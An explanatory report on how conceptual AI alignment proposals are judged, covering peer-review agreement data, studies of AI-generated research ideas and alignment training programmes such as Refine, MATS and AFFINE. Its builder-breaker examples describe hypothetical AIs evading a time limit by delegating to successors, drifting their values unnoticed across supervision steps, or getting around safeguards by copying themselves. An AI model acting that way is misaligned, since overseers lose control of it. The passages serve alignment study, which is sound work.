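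Carlsmith's category of conceptual alignment research includes proposals nobody can test yet, accounts of how AI could become dangerous, attempts to define vague concepts precisely, and safety cases, which are arguments that a system is safe enough to use. He thinks humanity has a much weaker record of reaching agreement by argument alone, as in philosophy, futurism and some political debates, than it has in science. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* raises the possibility that philosophy, and ethics in particular, is harder to judge than other conceptual work, because good answers may be specific to humans rather than objectively correct.

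Turning an argument into mathematics makes only part of it easier to judge. A trained reader can check Snyder's proof that his two requirements conflict, but no proof can show that those requirements capture what people want from an agent they can shut down. Carlsmith's impression is that much of the value of formal alignment work is supposed to come from capturing an intuitive idea, and he counts that part of the work as conceptual.

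A commenter objected that ordinary science also depends on conceptual thinking. The commenter had looked up how long nerve cells take to reabsorb neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between them, and found figures of about 1 and 10 milliseconds. Repeating the experiments would presumably produce both figures again. The commenter thought the lower figure measured how quickly the chemical cleared the gap between the cells, mostly by drifting away rather than being reabsorbed. The commenter expected some alignment experiments to contain the same sort of mistake. If so, a proposal could do well on a repeatable test that measures the wrong thing.

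Carlsmith replied that an experiment could probably test this explanation once somebody had proposed it. The commenter's next point, which was harder to answer, was that people can usually confirm an omission that an AI reviewer points out, but not its verdict that a paper is missing nothing. This affects any favourable appraisal, because calling a proposal promising implies that it isn't missing anything crucial.

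Another participant suggested aiming lower, for example by requiring only that an AI isn't much worse than human researchers at raising important considerations. Carlsmith answered that developers face the same difficulty when they automate other research, so they have commercial reasons to overcome it. But those reasons may not lead to a solution soon enough to help alignment. In reply to another reader, Carlsmith accepted that research on AI capabilities could well be inherently easier to automate than alignment research.

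Funders can avoid much of this difficulty by asking for research that experiments can evaluate. Carlsmith cites an Open Philanthropy call for proposals as a good illustration of empirical alignment research, and notes that only a few parts of it concerned theoretical or conceptual work. Reviewers probably find empirical applications easier to compare, but researchers with a new scheme for a problem like ELK have fewer places to apply.

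### Judging the author instead

People who can't judge a proposal can still judge where it came from, which Carlsmith calls process-focused evaluation. Someone who doesn't understand string theory can't tell whether a textbook on it is accurate, but can find out whether its authors are well regarded and whether other physicists reviewed it. Colleagues also usually have good evidence that the author was honestly trying to get the right answer.

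Soares thought one summary of Armstrong's research sounded promising, but he said he was sceptical because Armstrong's phrases had often appealed to him at first and disappointed him once he looked into the details. That experience is useful evidence that the summary didn't contain, but it could also lead him to overlook a good idea from someone whose earlier ones he disliked.

Honesty doesn't settle these disagreements either. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that the effective altruism movement had spent ten years arguing about whether to believe him or Christiano. Yudkowsky considered both of them honest, but people still couldn't work out who was right.

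A track record also requires outcomes that can be checked. Weather forecasters can build one because everyone finds out whether it rained, but a conceptual researcher's reputation comes mostly from what other people thought of earlier work, which may never have been tested. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay argued that bad philosophers can therefore get promoted and hire other bad philosophers. A reviewer of Soares's essay saw a similar danger in alignment, where experts' salaries and standing depend on believing that their own work is good and tractable.

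Researchers can make this kind of judgement easier by showing how they reached their conclusions. Christiano complained that he couldn't tell whether Soares had made a mistake, because Soares did his thinking in private and shared only the resulting intuitions. Publishing abandoned schemes along with the counterexamples that defeated them gives readers much more evidence to judge by.

### When many people have the same idea

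More than half of the names on ARC's list of ELK prize-winners appeared under one idea, making the reporter useful to another AI. This is weaker evidence that the idea is good than independent agreement would be, because the prize-winners had all read the same report and some had probably talked to each other. The entrant who reviewed the report recalled weekend retreats about ELK and people in Berkeley sharing training strategies over lunch and dinner, and had some sympathy with the view that all this reduced independent thinking.

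Suppose 10% of ideas are promising, and a promising idea is twice as likely to occur to any given researcher as an unpromising one. If five researchers arrive at an idea independently, each doubles the odds that it is promising. The odds rise from 1:9 to 32:9, a probability of 78%. If all five got the idea from the same conversation, their agreement should count only once, so the odds rise only to 2:9, a probability of 18%.

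Even the 78% figure depends on promising ideas coming to mind more easily, and an idea may come to mind only because it is the obvious next step. For example, rewarding useful answers was the obvious reply to the random-seed reporter, and many versions of it still failed. If how easily an idea comes to mind is unrelated to its promise, the probability stays at 10% even after five independent discoveries.

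Convergence on an idea is better evidence about its novelty than about whether it works. If more than a dozen people think of the same idea within two months of reading the same report, it was probably close to what the report already contained.

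## How accurate are expert judgements of new research ideas?

In many fields, someone eventually carries out an idea, so researchers can measure the accuracy of expert judgements by comparing what experts expected with what happened. Most studies of expert review instead measure how often experts agree. Agreement isn't enough to show accuracy, because experts can share a mistaken belief.

### Two committees for every paper

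The organisers of NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that Leike uses as an example, have twice measured how often two committees agree about the same papers. In 2014 the programme chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees (*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger version from 2021, in which the committees didn't know that anyone else was judging the same papers.

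| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which they disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

The 2021 figure matches the 77% agreement that Leike cites, but most of that agreement would occur by chance. If each committee accepted 22.7% of papers at random, they would disagree on

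2 × 0.227 × 0.773 ≈ 35.1%

of them and agree on the other 65%. The real committees removed only about a third of the disagreement that random decisions would produce. About half of the accepted papers would have changed if different people had reviewed them.

The committees agreed least about which papers were best. In 2021 one committee recommended 29 papers for a talk or other special recognition and the other recommended 25, but only three papers were on both lists. A funder who wants the two or three most promising proposals out of a hundred faces a similar task. Unanimity within a panel isn't much reassurance either, since for 24 papers each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions.

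The organisers later showed the senior reviewers of the disputed papers what the other committee had written. In 48% of the responses, the reviewers said that the paper was borderline and that there had been no real disagreement. In another 45%, they stood by their own committee, and in only 7% they thought the other one was right. Some of the disputes that look like differences in taste arose because one committee had missed an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work that the other had found.

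### Agreement about grants

Grant reviewers judge research that hasn't happened yet, so their task is closer to evaluating an alignment proposal. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites scores for agreement between reviewers of 0.18 to 0.37 for nine programmes at the US National Science Foundation and 0.38 to 0.55 at the Austrian Science Fund, where 1 is perfect agreement.

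Some funders get higher figures. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found high agreement among reviewers of applications to a European Union fellowship and training scheme, which may partly reflect the high quality of the applications. *A retrospective analysis of the peer review*, which studied 50,727 later applications to the scheme, had more mixed results. All three reviewers' scores were within 10 points of each other for 25% of the applications, and no two were that close for 12%.

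Choosing reviewers differently might not help much. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. Most of the effects were small for the factors it examined, including reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to each other.

In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. A gap like this can appear even when decisions are random, so it does not by itself show that people recognise bad research more reliably than good research. If two committees each accepted 22.7% of papers at random, the second would reject 77% of the papers the first rejected, but accept only 23% of those the first accepted.

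### What agreement implies about accuracy

Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that accept whichever papers have the most references. The committees would always agree with each other, but their decisions would have nothing to do with quality.

They also split each score in the 2014 data into three parts:

score = shared opinion of the paper + reviewer's general leniency + reviewer's own opinion of the paper.

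Leaving leniency aside, the reviewers' shared opinion and each reviewer's own opinion each accounted for about half of the variation in scores. Cortes and Lawrence call the shared part objective quality, but it could also include shared prejudices, since their method can't distinguish shared correct judgements from shared mistakes.

Agreement does still put a rough limit on accuracy. Suppose two committees have nothing in common except some knowledge of which papers are good. If their scores correlate at 0.59, each committee's scores must correlate with true quality at √0.59, or about 0.77. If they share prejudices as well, the correlation with quality is lower, and it could be zero. When scores and quality both follow bell curves, a judge whose scores correlate with quality at r picks the better of two papers with probability

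½ + arcsin(r) / π,

with the angle in radians. A correlation of 0.77 gives 78%, and a correlation of zero gives 50%. The agreement at NeurIPS is compatible with anything in between.

Cortes and Lawrence measured accuracy by comparing reviewers' scores with the number of citations the 2014 papers had received seven years later. Scores had almost no correlation with citations among the 414 accepted papers (r = 0.05) and a correlation of 0.22 among the 680 rejected papers they could trace. By the formula, these correlations are equivalent to picking the more cited of two papers about 52% and 57% of the time. One rejected paper was cited more than all but two of the accepted ones.

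Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. That may be true, but the committees accepted papers largely for their high scores, so the accepted papers had a narrow range of scores, which lowers any correlation between scores and citations. Citations also measure attention as much as quality. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews correlated with citations (r = 0.25) more strongly than their scores did, perhaps because clearly written papers make reviewers confident and are also easier to cite.

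The evidence on grant review is also discouraging. *Registered report protocol*, a plan for a study of agreement among grant reviewers, quotes a literature review that calls peer review "at best, a weak predictor of future research performance". The protocol adds that some disagreement is desirable because reviewers bring different expertise.

### Novelty and closeness to the subject

In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) tested whether reviewers' scores depend on how well the reviewers know the subject. They helped a US medical school run a competition for research ideas on endocrine diseases, and randomly assigned 15 of the 150 proposals to each of 142 researchers. Reviewers didn't know who had written a proposal or who else was reviewing it.

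Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own field. Scores from close and distant reviewers differed by 1.1 points on a 10-point scale. If only the closest experts had scored the proposals, the average proposal would have moved more than 30 places in the ranking.

Boudreau and colleagues considered three explanations for why reviewers more distant from a proposal's topic gave higher scores. If these reviewers simply knew less, their scores would be more scattered but no higher on average. If reviewers were protecting their own interests, the scores should have shown other patterns that didn't appear. The explanation that fitted best was that experts notice more, and most of what non-experts miss in a proposal is its faults. The results also suggested that the experts' ranking was more meaningful than the average of a larger, less knowledgeable group, particularly among the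 best proposals.

A specialist may score a proposal low for reasons other than rivalry, and a generalist may like it only because they haven't seen its flaws. A funder who sends one alignment proposal to specialists and another to generalists can't compare the two scores directly.

Scores rose as proposals went from unoriginal to slightly novel, then fell for the most novel ones, by about as much as they fell with closeness. This finding is less secure because researchers can't randomly vary a proposal's novelty while keeping everything else about it the same. Boudreau and colleagues also had no measure of the proposals' true quality, so they couldn't rule out that very novel proposals are worse on average and deserve their lower scores.

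### Do people who create ideas judge them better?

Berg (2016), in *Balancing on the Creative High-Wire*, asked 339 circus professionals to predict how well new acts would do with audiences, and compared their forecasts with the acts' actual popularity. The popularity data came from more than 13,000 audience members, according to a blog post by Roberto (2016).

People who created circus acts were better than managers at predicting the success of other people's acts, especially unconventional ones. Managers tended to undervalue novelty. Government Executive's *The Best Judge of An Employee's Ideas Isn’t a Boss, but Coworkers* (2016) reports that they also did no better than ordinary people with no circus background. But creators had no such advantage when they judged their own acts.

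This result is one of the few signs that proposing ideas could make people better at judging them. INSEAD Knowledge describes the theory behind it, which is that creators practise both divergent thinking and the convergent thinking used in analysis, while managers mostly practise convergent thinking. The circus data alone can't show that creating acts improved anyone's judgement, since people who are good at judging new acts may be more likely to become and remain creators.

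The result is also consistent with the laboratory finding that skill at having ideas and at judging them correlate at only 0.13. Berg compared creators with managers, and creators could be better judges on average even if the most inventive creators judged no better than other creators. The practical advice for an organisation is the same either way. Berg told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2016) that it may be a mistake to separate creators and managers completely.

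The Association for Psychological Science's *Who's the Better Judge of a Good Idea* also quotes his warning that people's forecasts of new ideas are likely to get worse, or at best stay the same, as their knowledge of the field grows. Boudreau's results point the other way. One possible reason is that a circus act succeeds if an audience enjoys it, and experience in the circus may give people fixed ideas about what audiences enjoy. A medical hypothesis succeeds only if it is true, and specialists know more of the facts it has to fit.

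### The same ideas before and after the experiment

The evidence closest to alignment comes from studies of AI research. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, 2024) asked 49 researchers to each propose a new way of prompting a language model, and had an AI agent write proposals on the same topics. They used a model to put all the proposals into one writing style, so that reviewers couldn't easily tell which ones the AI had written. In 298 blind reviews, 79 experts rated the AI's ideas as significantly more novel than the human ones.

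Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then tested these ratings in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea; 19 of the ideas came from people and 24 from the AI. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each running the experiments and writing a short paper. New reviewers, who didn't know where the ideas had come from, scored the results.

| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, on paper | AI ideas, carried out |
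|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Before the experiments, the AI's ideas led on every measure. Afterwards they trailed on every measure, though with so few projects these final differences could be due to chance. The AI's scores also fell more, and that difference was statistically significant. Si's team let the researchers change only details such as which datasets to use, so altered methods don't explain the larger fall. In six projects the researchers replaced an expensive human-rater study with an automatic test, but excluding those six did not change the conclusions.

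The AI in this experiment was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is more than two years old, so the scores are a poor guide to the ideas that current models produce. The reviewers' accuracy depended on the source of the idea. On average, they rated human ideas about right on novelty, excitement and effectiveness, but overrated the AI's ideas on all three. Bowkis and colleagues expect something similar in alignment.

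Within each group, the early ratings barely predicted which ideas would do well. Overall scores for the written ideas correlated with the later overall scores at 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. For effectiveness scores, the correlations were 0.02 and 0.17. With only about 20 ideas in each group, the true correlations could be moderately positive or negative. The later scores are also noisy, since reviewers disagree even about finished papers. When the two NeurIPS committees scored the same papers, their scores correlated at only about 0.6.

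Reviewers' comments help explain the change. When they had only the written ideas, many assumed the method would work and considered how good the paper would be if it did. One reviewer called the outcome "pretty hard to predict" and said the score depended entirely on the experiments. Once they saw the results, reviewers also noticed problems that had been there from the start, such as a missing comparison with an obvious alternative or a method that cost too much to run.

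### Which of two ideas will work?

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked experts to predict which of two methods from a published paper had done better on a set of benchmarks, so each answer could be marked right or wrong. The methods might be, for instance, two ways of getting past a model's safety training. Twenty-five specialists, in groups of five, answered questions on their own topics and spent about nine minutes on each answer.

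The majority vote of the five experts was right on 48.9% of the 45 pairs, about the same as chance. Using the most accurate specialist on each topic raised this to 60%, but that overstates their accuracy, because Wen's team picked them using the same 45 pairs.

Individual experts agreed with their group's majority 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare with the agreement at NeurIPS. That comparison is misleading, because each expert's own vote helps to decide the majority. Five people tossing coins would split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2 with probabilities 1/16, 5/16 and 10/16, so on average they would agree with their own majority

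1/16 × 100% + 5/16 × 80% + 10/16 × 60% ≈ 69%

of the time. The experts agreed only slightly more than that. It would be wrong to say that they confidently shared a mistaken view. Mostly they had no shared view, and a figure of 75% made it look as if they did.

Wen's team also trained GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier comparisons and let it search older papers. It got 29 of the same 45 pairs right (64.4%), seven more than the experts. It got 77% right on the full test of 1,585 pairs from all areas of AI, so the experts' pairs were harder than average. Before this training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%. The trained system also judged 33 comparisons based on the unpublished projects from Si's study and got 21 right (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

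The trained system gives no reasons for its answers. When Wen's team trained the model to write out its reasoning first, its accuracy dropped to about 48%. A researcher can use the more accurate version to decide what to try first, but has no reasoning to check.

In a follow-up, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), small models trained on past results matched or beat much larger models without that training. The data covered only language tasks, and the researchers haven't yet shown how much such a model helps someone choose which ideas to pursue. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that models writing ordinary reviews focus on technical validity and pay less attention to novelty than expert reviewers do.

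### When nobody can carry the idea out

These results should apply fairly directly to alignment proposals that aim to raise a benchmark score, like those Chen and colleagues gave to AI agents. Six of the 43 ideas in Si's second study were about AI safety. A funder who doubts the reviewers of a benchmark-focused proposal can pay for a quick experiment.

A scheme for ELK is judged only as an untested idea, the stage at which Si's reviewers were least reliable. Its reviewers also have to assume that training would produce the direct translator, which is the uncertain part, and no experiment will later correct them. Working through a counterexample in detail can partly replace an experiment, because it forces people to think about how the scheme would run. But it can't show that a strange-looking proposal works.

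Alignment researchers who judge conceptual proposals also rarely find out whether they were right. The specialists in Wen's study work in a field where experiments constantly show which ideas fail, and they still did no better than chance on hard questions, so there is little reason to expect alignment researchers to do better. The lack of feedback also affects AI judges. Wen's model improved by learning from 6,000 known outcomes, and nobody has a comparable list for conceptual alignment proposals. A model trained instead on researchers' opinions, like those in *TASTE*, could learn to agree with them without becoming more accurate.

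Even weak judgement helps when there are many ideas to choose from. If the quality of ten proposals follows a bell curve, the best will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. If a reviewer's scores correlate with quality at 0.2, the proposal they score highest will on average be a fifth as far above the mean, or about 0.3 standard deviations. That is better than choosing at random, but not by enough to justify rejecting the other nine.

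Cortes and Lawrence point out that it may be better for reviewers to make different mistakes than the same ones. Suppose any one funder has an 80% chance of rejecting a promising but unusual alignment proposal. If three funders judge it independently, the chance that all of them reject it is 0.8³, or about 51%. If they share a prejudice that leads them all to the same decision, the chance stays at 80%.

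## What happened when alignment programmes tried to train people to produce new proposals?

Since 2022, several programmes have tried to increase the supply of alignment proposals by training people to find new research directions. These programmes are the closest thing to a direct test of whether people can learn to produce proposals, but their published accounts don't compare participants with similar people who didn't take part.

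### Refine

Conjecture, an AI alignment company, ran a three-month research incubator called Refine from August to October 2022. Its director, Adam Shimi, thought conceptual alignment research had too few different approaches. He partly blamed mentoring, because newcomers who learn from an established researcher also learn to see the problem that researcher's way, which makes it harder for them to find a very different approach. Shimi therefore gave the feedback himself, as a generalist with no particular research agenda to pass on.

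Shimi selected five people. Two knew the field well, two had thought a lot about alignment on their own, and one was fairly new to it. They spent two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on how anyone can gain knowledge about alignment. For the next ten weeks, each participant repeatedly came up with an idea, discussed its assumptions and limits with Shimi, and then either developed it further or wrote it up and started on another.

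Refine aimed to produce researchers with "their own radically different agendas". Shimi scored it 0 out of 5 by that standard in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022). Two participants were pursuing their own research ideas, but these weren't radically different from established approaches. One was still working out a direction, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly.

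Other results were better. The participants published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. All five said they would highly recommend the programme and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. Several alignment researchers told Shimi that the participants understood the problem deeply by the end. He adds that other researchers gave negative feedback and that some participants already worked in alignment, so it isn't clear how much of this understanding came from Refine.

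With only five participants, a score of zero is weak evidence. If each participant has a probability p of developing a radically new agenda, the chance that none of them does is

(1 − p)⁵.

The chance that nobody succeeds is 90% if each person's chance of success (p) is 2%, and still 59% if the programme raises p to 10%. So an incubator that made people five times as likely to succeed would, more often than not, have had no successes either.

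### Why Shimi thought it missed its target

Shimi's first explanation was recruitment. He had advertised mostly on websites and chat groups of the effective altruism and rationalist communities, so the applicants were similar in many ways, and he would never have attracted a linguist or a sociologist. He also thought he should have selected more strictly for four traits: wanting to start on conceptual alignment as soon as possible, coping with the difficulties of independent research, generating ideas, and learning from mistakes. Most participants did well on these overall, but each had at least one to improve.

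He would also have started the programme with explicit exercises, a quick tour of existing research, and a period of finding as many flaws as possible in models of alignment, because he came to believe that people need these before they can quickly produce worthwhile conceptual work. His feedback would then have been more useful, because he would have spent less effort translating participants' ideas into terms relevant to alignment.

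This resembles Schneier's advice that people should break ciphers before designing them. But Shimi reached his view by looking back on one group, and he had no plans to test it on a second. He had also begun to doubt that training people to find new directions was the right goal, because it leaves the hardest question, what would solve alignment, to the trainees. He preferred to work on that question himself.

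More than a year later, another researcher thought Shimi had judged Refine too harshly. In their view, even a programme that did everything right would rarely produce a completely new direction, and its most common success would be a variation on an existing approach. By that standard, the two participants with their own research ideas might count as successes. The researcher also thought three months was clearly too short.

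Someone else in the same discussion suggested asking established researchers whether participants seemed to be moving towards promising directions. One sign would be that participants could both generate ideas freely and discard the bad ones. This would at least assess the two skills separately, but it would replace a harsh measure with expert opinion about people whose ideas nobody can test yet.

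### Apprenticeship at MATS

MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) took the opposite approach to mentoring. Commenters on Conjecture's review described the programme as an apprenticeship in which each participant works with one established researcher. Some mentors encourage new agendas, but the programme doesn't emphasise them. One commenter, who took part in the 2021–22 pilot, remembered it as more open-ended than later rounds and found that helpful at the time.

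The MATS research phase lasts ten weeks, but the programme's *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024) acknowledges that people usually need years to develop the skills to contribute. MATS therefore finds it more reliable to choose applicants who are "90 percent of the way there" than to train even a fast learner from scratch. Because of this selection, we can't tell from its graduates' success how much the ten weeks added.

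MATS participants rated seminars and a reading course lower when attendance was mandatory than when it was optional. Attendance at optional sessions fell as participants became absorbed in their own projects. However, the ratings don't measure how much participants learned, and people may not enjoy the exercises that teach them most.

### What employers say about people with new ideas

For the same report, MATS interviewed 31 senior figures in AI safety and sorted researchers into three types. Connectors link theory with experiments and use their own high-level ideas to choose research directions. MATS's examples of Connectors include Christiano, Shlegeris and Turner. Iterators run and improve experiments quickly, and Amplifiers mainly manage and communicate.

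Connectors are most like builders, but they also do a lot of breaking. The interviewees repeatedly said that Connectors don't fully develop their skills through study and experiments alone. Connectors also read widely and regularly argue with a network of people, whose criticism helps them turn their first intuitions into usable research plans. If that is right, people may need to practise proposing and refuting together, even if the two abilities are different.

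Few organisations wanted to hire a Connector, though most would make an exception for an experienced one with a strong record. Small organisations had usually formed around one founder's ideas and needed people to carry them out. Funders of independent researchers preferred applications on a few existing directions to many speculative new ones. When MATS asked one interviewee about hiring another person with big ideas, they said the ideas would have to be really good, because a lot of "idea guys" didn't have very good ones.

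New research directions may be valuable even if demand for them is low. A commenter compared the survey to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. A new direction often needs a new organisation, and people who already run organisations aren't looking for rivals to their own ideas.

MATS knew of no formula for producing Connectors or identifying them in advance. A few interviewees thought intelligence or programming tests would be enough to identify them. The most widely accepted method was for several experts to talk with a candidate, usually over weeks. MATS decided to offer Connectors something closer to a residency than a bootcamp, with regular contact with other researchers and less emphasis on short-term output.

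John Teichman repeated the exercise for MATS in late 2025, with 23 interviews. In *AI Safety Talent Needs in 2026*, he reports that organisations still preferred Iterators, but most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine work of running experiments. He describes research taste as perhaps the most essential and elusive skill to develop. It includes recognising promising directions and setting priorities without constant guidance, so for alignment proposals it is mostly skill at appraising them.

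Employers also told Teichman that three-month projects are often too short to distinguish people who can work independently from those who do well only under close supervision. The central idea of an apprentice's good project may have come from the mentor. Some organisations asked for structured evaluations from mentors, which could help by showing who contributed what.

Under another copy of the 2024 report, *Talent Needs in Technical AI Safety*, a commenter argued that present demand should not guide newcomers. The commenter compared research on current AI systems to searching under a streetlight because the light is better there, and wanted much more funding for talented newcomers to work independently on the core difficulties, even at the expense of existing research. Another commenter doubted that the most useful research is what looks most promising beforehand, and suggested that it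 may instead come from someone trying a simple experiment and following up a surprising result. The two commenters would design quite different training, and neither could cite a programme that had tried both approaches.

### Wentworth's exercises

John Wentworth, a MATS mentor, used the programme's summer 2022 round to try out his ideas about producing strong researchers. In *MATS Models* (2022), he describes putting participants into teams of three. In each team, one member specialised in theory, one in experiments, and one in explaining ideas and helping the others put theirs into words.

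One of his exercises was the Game Tree of Alignment. Participants list strategies for solving alignment, ways each could fail, ways to fix it, and ways the fixes could fail. When the list becomes unmanageable, they look for problems that keep coming up. About 15 people wrote one together as a huge nested list, and many complained that they couldn't keep track of it.

Wentworth believes that most newcomers spend years on minor problems or strategies that won't work. He hopes the builder-breaker game will show them sooner which difficulties they can't avoid. His main example is ontology identification, the problem of finding the things people care about in an AI's model of the world. The ELK reporter also has to solve this problem. He notes that Christiano arrived at it within months of adopting the builder-breaker game, after years of what Wentworth considers unproductive work. However, Christiano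 is only one person, and those years may have given him the knowledge that made the game productive.

Wentworth would count the game a success if everyone who played it ended up working on ontology identification, because he wants people to find the right problem quickly, even if others have already found it. Refine would have counted the same result as a failure, because it wanted people to find different problems. A programme can therefore make people better at choosing what to work on without making them more original.

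Another exercise protects new ideas from early criticism. One person tries to turn an intuitive argument into a mathematical conjecture while a partner asks for concrete examples and repeats the idea back. The partner mustn't suggest solutions or failure modes, because somebody else's idea can easily replace a vague intuition. This need not conflict with Shimi's advice to start by looking for flaws, since people could practise that on existing proposals first, then hold back criticism while a colleague is still working out a new one.

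Wentworth had three weeks for training and thought he would need more like a year to produce researchers with skills like his own. They would spend part of that year on technical study and part trying to solve famously hard problems, such as factoring large numbers quickly, with at least a month on each problem. Participants told him that doing each workshop once was valuable, but he wrote that he didn't know whether the workshops taught lasting skills.

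### A participant's record of the training

A later group trained for six weeks, with four sessions a week that usually lasted about an hour each. A participant describes every session in *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*. On the second day, the group did the Game Tree exercise in teams of two or three. One person listed as many proposals as possible and the others tried to break them.

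The participant found that this required already knowing many proposals and their weaknesses. That limits it as a test of either skill, since someone who has read more will do better even without any new ideas. The participant suggested using it to learn the literature, and it could still be a good way to do that.

In several exercises, people practised finding flaws. For example, they read summaries of experiments and explained how each might fail to measure what the researchers thought it measured. In other exercises, they had to come up with new ideas. One participant found it surprisingly easy to have interesting ideas when defining an agent's boundaries mathematically, but had little success inventing measuring instruments for alignment or designing programs for an imaginary computer with unlimited speed.

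Wentworth replied that many exercises had needed more time, but he thought his real mistake was the conjecture workshop. Many people had turned an intuitive concept into a formal definition but stopped without claiming that anything followed from it. He had run the workshop before with people selected differently, and they had needed quite different help. So even a teacher with a clear method for producing new theory may have to find out which step a particular group can't do.

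### What people write when they play the game

One *Alignment Game Tree* document gives an example of a quick round, including a proposal to build an AI that works on a task for only five minutes with limited resources, so that it can't have much effect on the world.

| Builder | Breaker |
|---|---|
| Limit the AI to five minutes and few resources | It could delegate to another five-minute AI, and so on in an endless chain, or to an AI with no limit |
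| Limit its successors too, or forbid it to create any | The players note that a ban needs a rigorous definition of a successor |
| Make the AI want to do the task within five minutes, so that delegating scores worse | Defining that goal rigorously may be as hard as aligning the AI in the first place |

The first objection is a real counterexample because it describes a specific way the AI could obey the rule and still cause harm. In another branch, a group of people supervises an AI slightly more intelligent than any one of them, then uses that AI to help supervise the next one. The breaker responds with an AI that changes its values so slightly at each step that nobody notices.

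Most of the other objections in the document are questions, such as how anyone would know that an AI had acquired human values. Such questions can expose a missing argument, but they apply to almost any proposal and don't meet the ELK report's standard of a concrete, consistent story. Anyone measuring whether people get better at refuting proposals would need to count valid counterexamples separately, because a longer list of objections might only mean that people had learned which questions to ask.

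### Written exercises for building and breaking

In June 2023, another researcher published a version of the game for people to play alone or with friends. In the builder phase, players write a plausible story about how humanity avoids a catastrophe from advanced AI. In the breaker phase, they add detail until they understand how the plan fails, and then try to repair it.

The example begins with a plan to build an oracle, an AI that only makes predictions and takes no actions. The breaker imagines that six months later a competitor builds an AI that does take actions. The oracle may be harmless, but nothing in the plan stops the competitor's AI from causing a disaster. The builder then proposes using the oracle to predict which research will be dangerous and how to persuade people to stop it.

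According to the instructions, people often can't think of a proposal. Those who get stuck can predict what will happen if nobody intervenes, describe how it goes wrong, and look for a fix. They then build a proposal from a refutation, much as Christiano does with his failure stories. For people who can't find a flaw, a commenter suggested imagining how a real person would get around the safeguards, then giving that person extra abilities, such as thinking ten times as fast or making ten copies of themselves.

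The exercise is meant to make up for the lack of experiments to learn from. But the only feedback players get is criticism from themselves and their friends, so if they all miss the same flaw, they may become more confident in a bad plan each time they play. The researcher who wrote the exercise had run an earlier version as a workshop, but was confident only that the basic idea was useful.

Demski gives a similar exercise in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*. Once players have a vague but plausible plan, they list the terms they would need to define before anyone could judge it, and try to define them. He recommends playing the game on the whole alignment problem before choosing a subproblem, because a solution to one part may not fit into any complete plan.

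### The ELK contest as a course

The ELK contest gave many people their first practice at this kind of thinking. One entrant, who later reviewed ARC's report, had joined soon after moving to Berkeley to learn about AI safety. This entrant benefited most from watching ARC repeatedly propose schemes and defeat them. The entrant also learned more about why alignment is difficult from having to explain why a scheme might produce the human simulator instead of the direct translator.

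The contest also brought people together. The reviewer guessed that at least 100 people had engaged with ELK, and quite possibly more than 500. One was a friend the reviewer had invited to Berkeley to work on it. The friend stayed to learn technical AI safety and later became a research resident at Anthropic. The reviewer thought the contest had probably sped this up a lot, but didn't know how many similar cases there were.

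Some people were confused about how ELK fitted into a larger plan. They asked whether it was the whole alignment problem, or whether it assumed somebody had already built an extremely capable AI without losing control of it. An entrant could therefore become good at producing and defeating ELK schemes while still unsure what a solution would achieve.

The review is evidence that the contest taught at least one person how ARC thinks. It is much weaker evidence that entrants got better at making or refuting proposals, since nobody tested them on a different problem afterwards.

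### AFFINE

Thirty people attended the first AFFINE seminar, held near Prague from 28 April to 28 May 2026. Its organisers think most training programmes push newcomers towards results they can show within a few months. In an unsettled field, the only dependable way to get such results is to adopt someone else's framing of the problem, so the organisers wanted people to spend a month looking for better framings.

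Most participants had a background in science, technology or mathematics, and their knowledge of alignment varied. *AFFINE a retrospective* (2026) reports that the programme included talks and individual sessions with mentors, but that participants mostly taught each other. They used an app to list topics they could explain and to book sessions with one another. The organisers expected this to produce more independent thinkers than working under a single mentor would, and they thought explaining an idea was a good way to find a new perspective on it.

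Participants found it hard to believe that nobody would judge their output. One wrote in the comments that the organisers had stopped everything halfway through because people were focusing too much on producing something they could show. According to the retrospective, the organisers finally got the message across by telling participants plainly that they were there for ambitious theory and weren't supposed to make significant headway in a month.

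The organisers said a reasonable measure of success would be how freely participants came to think, and then wrote, "We can't measure that". They pointed instead to the number of whiteboards that people had filled. They also reported average ratings out of ten:

| Participants' self-report | Average |
|---|---|
| Would recommend AFFINE | 9.1 |
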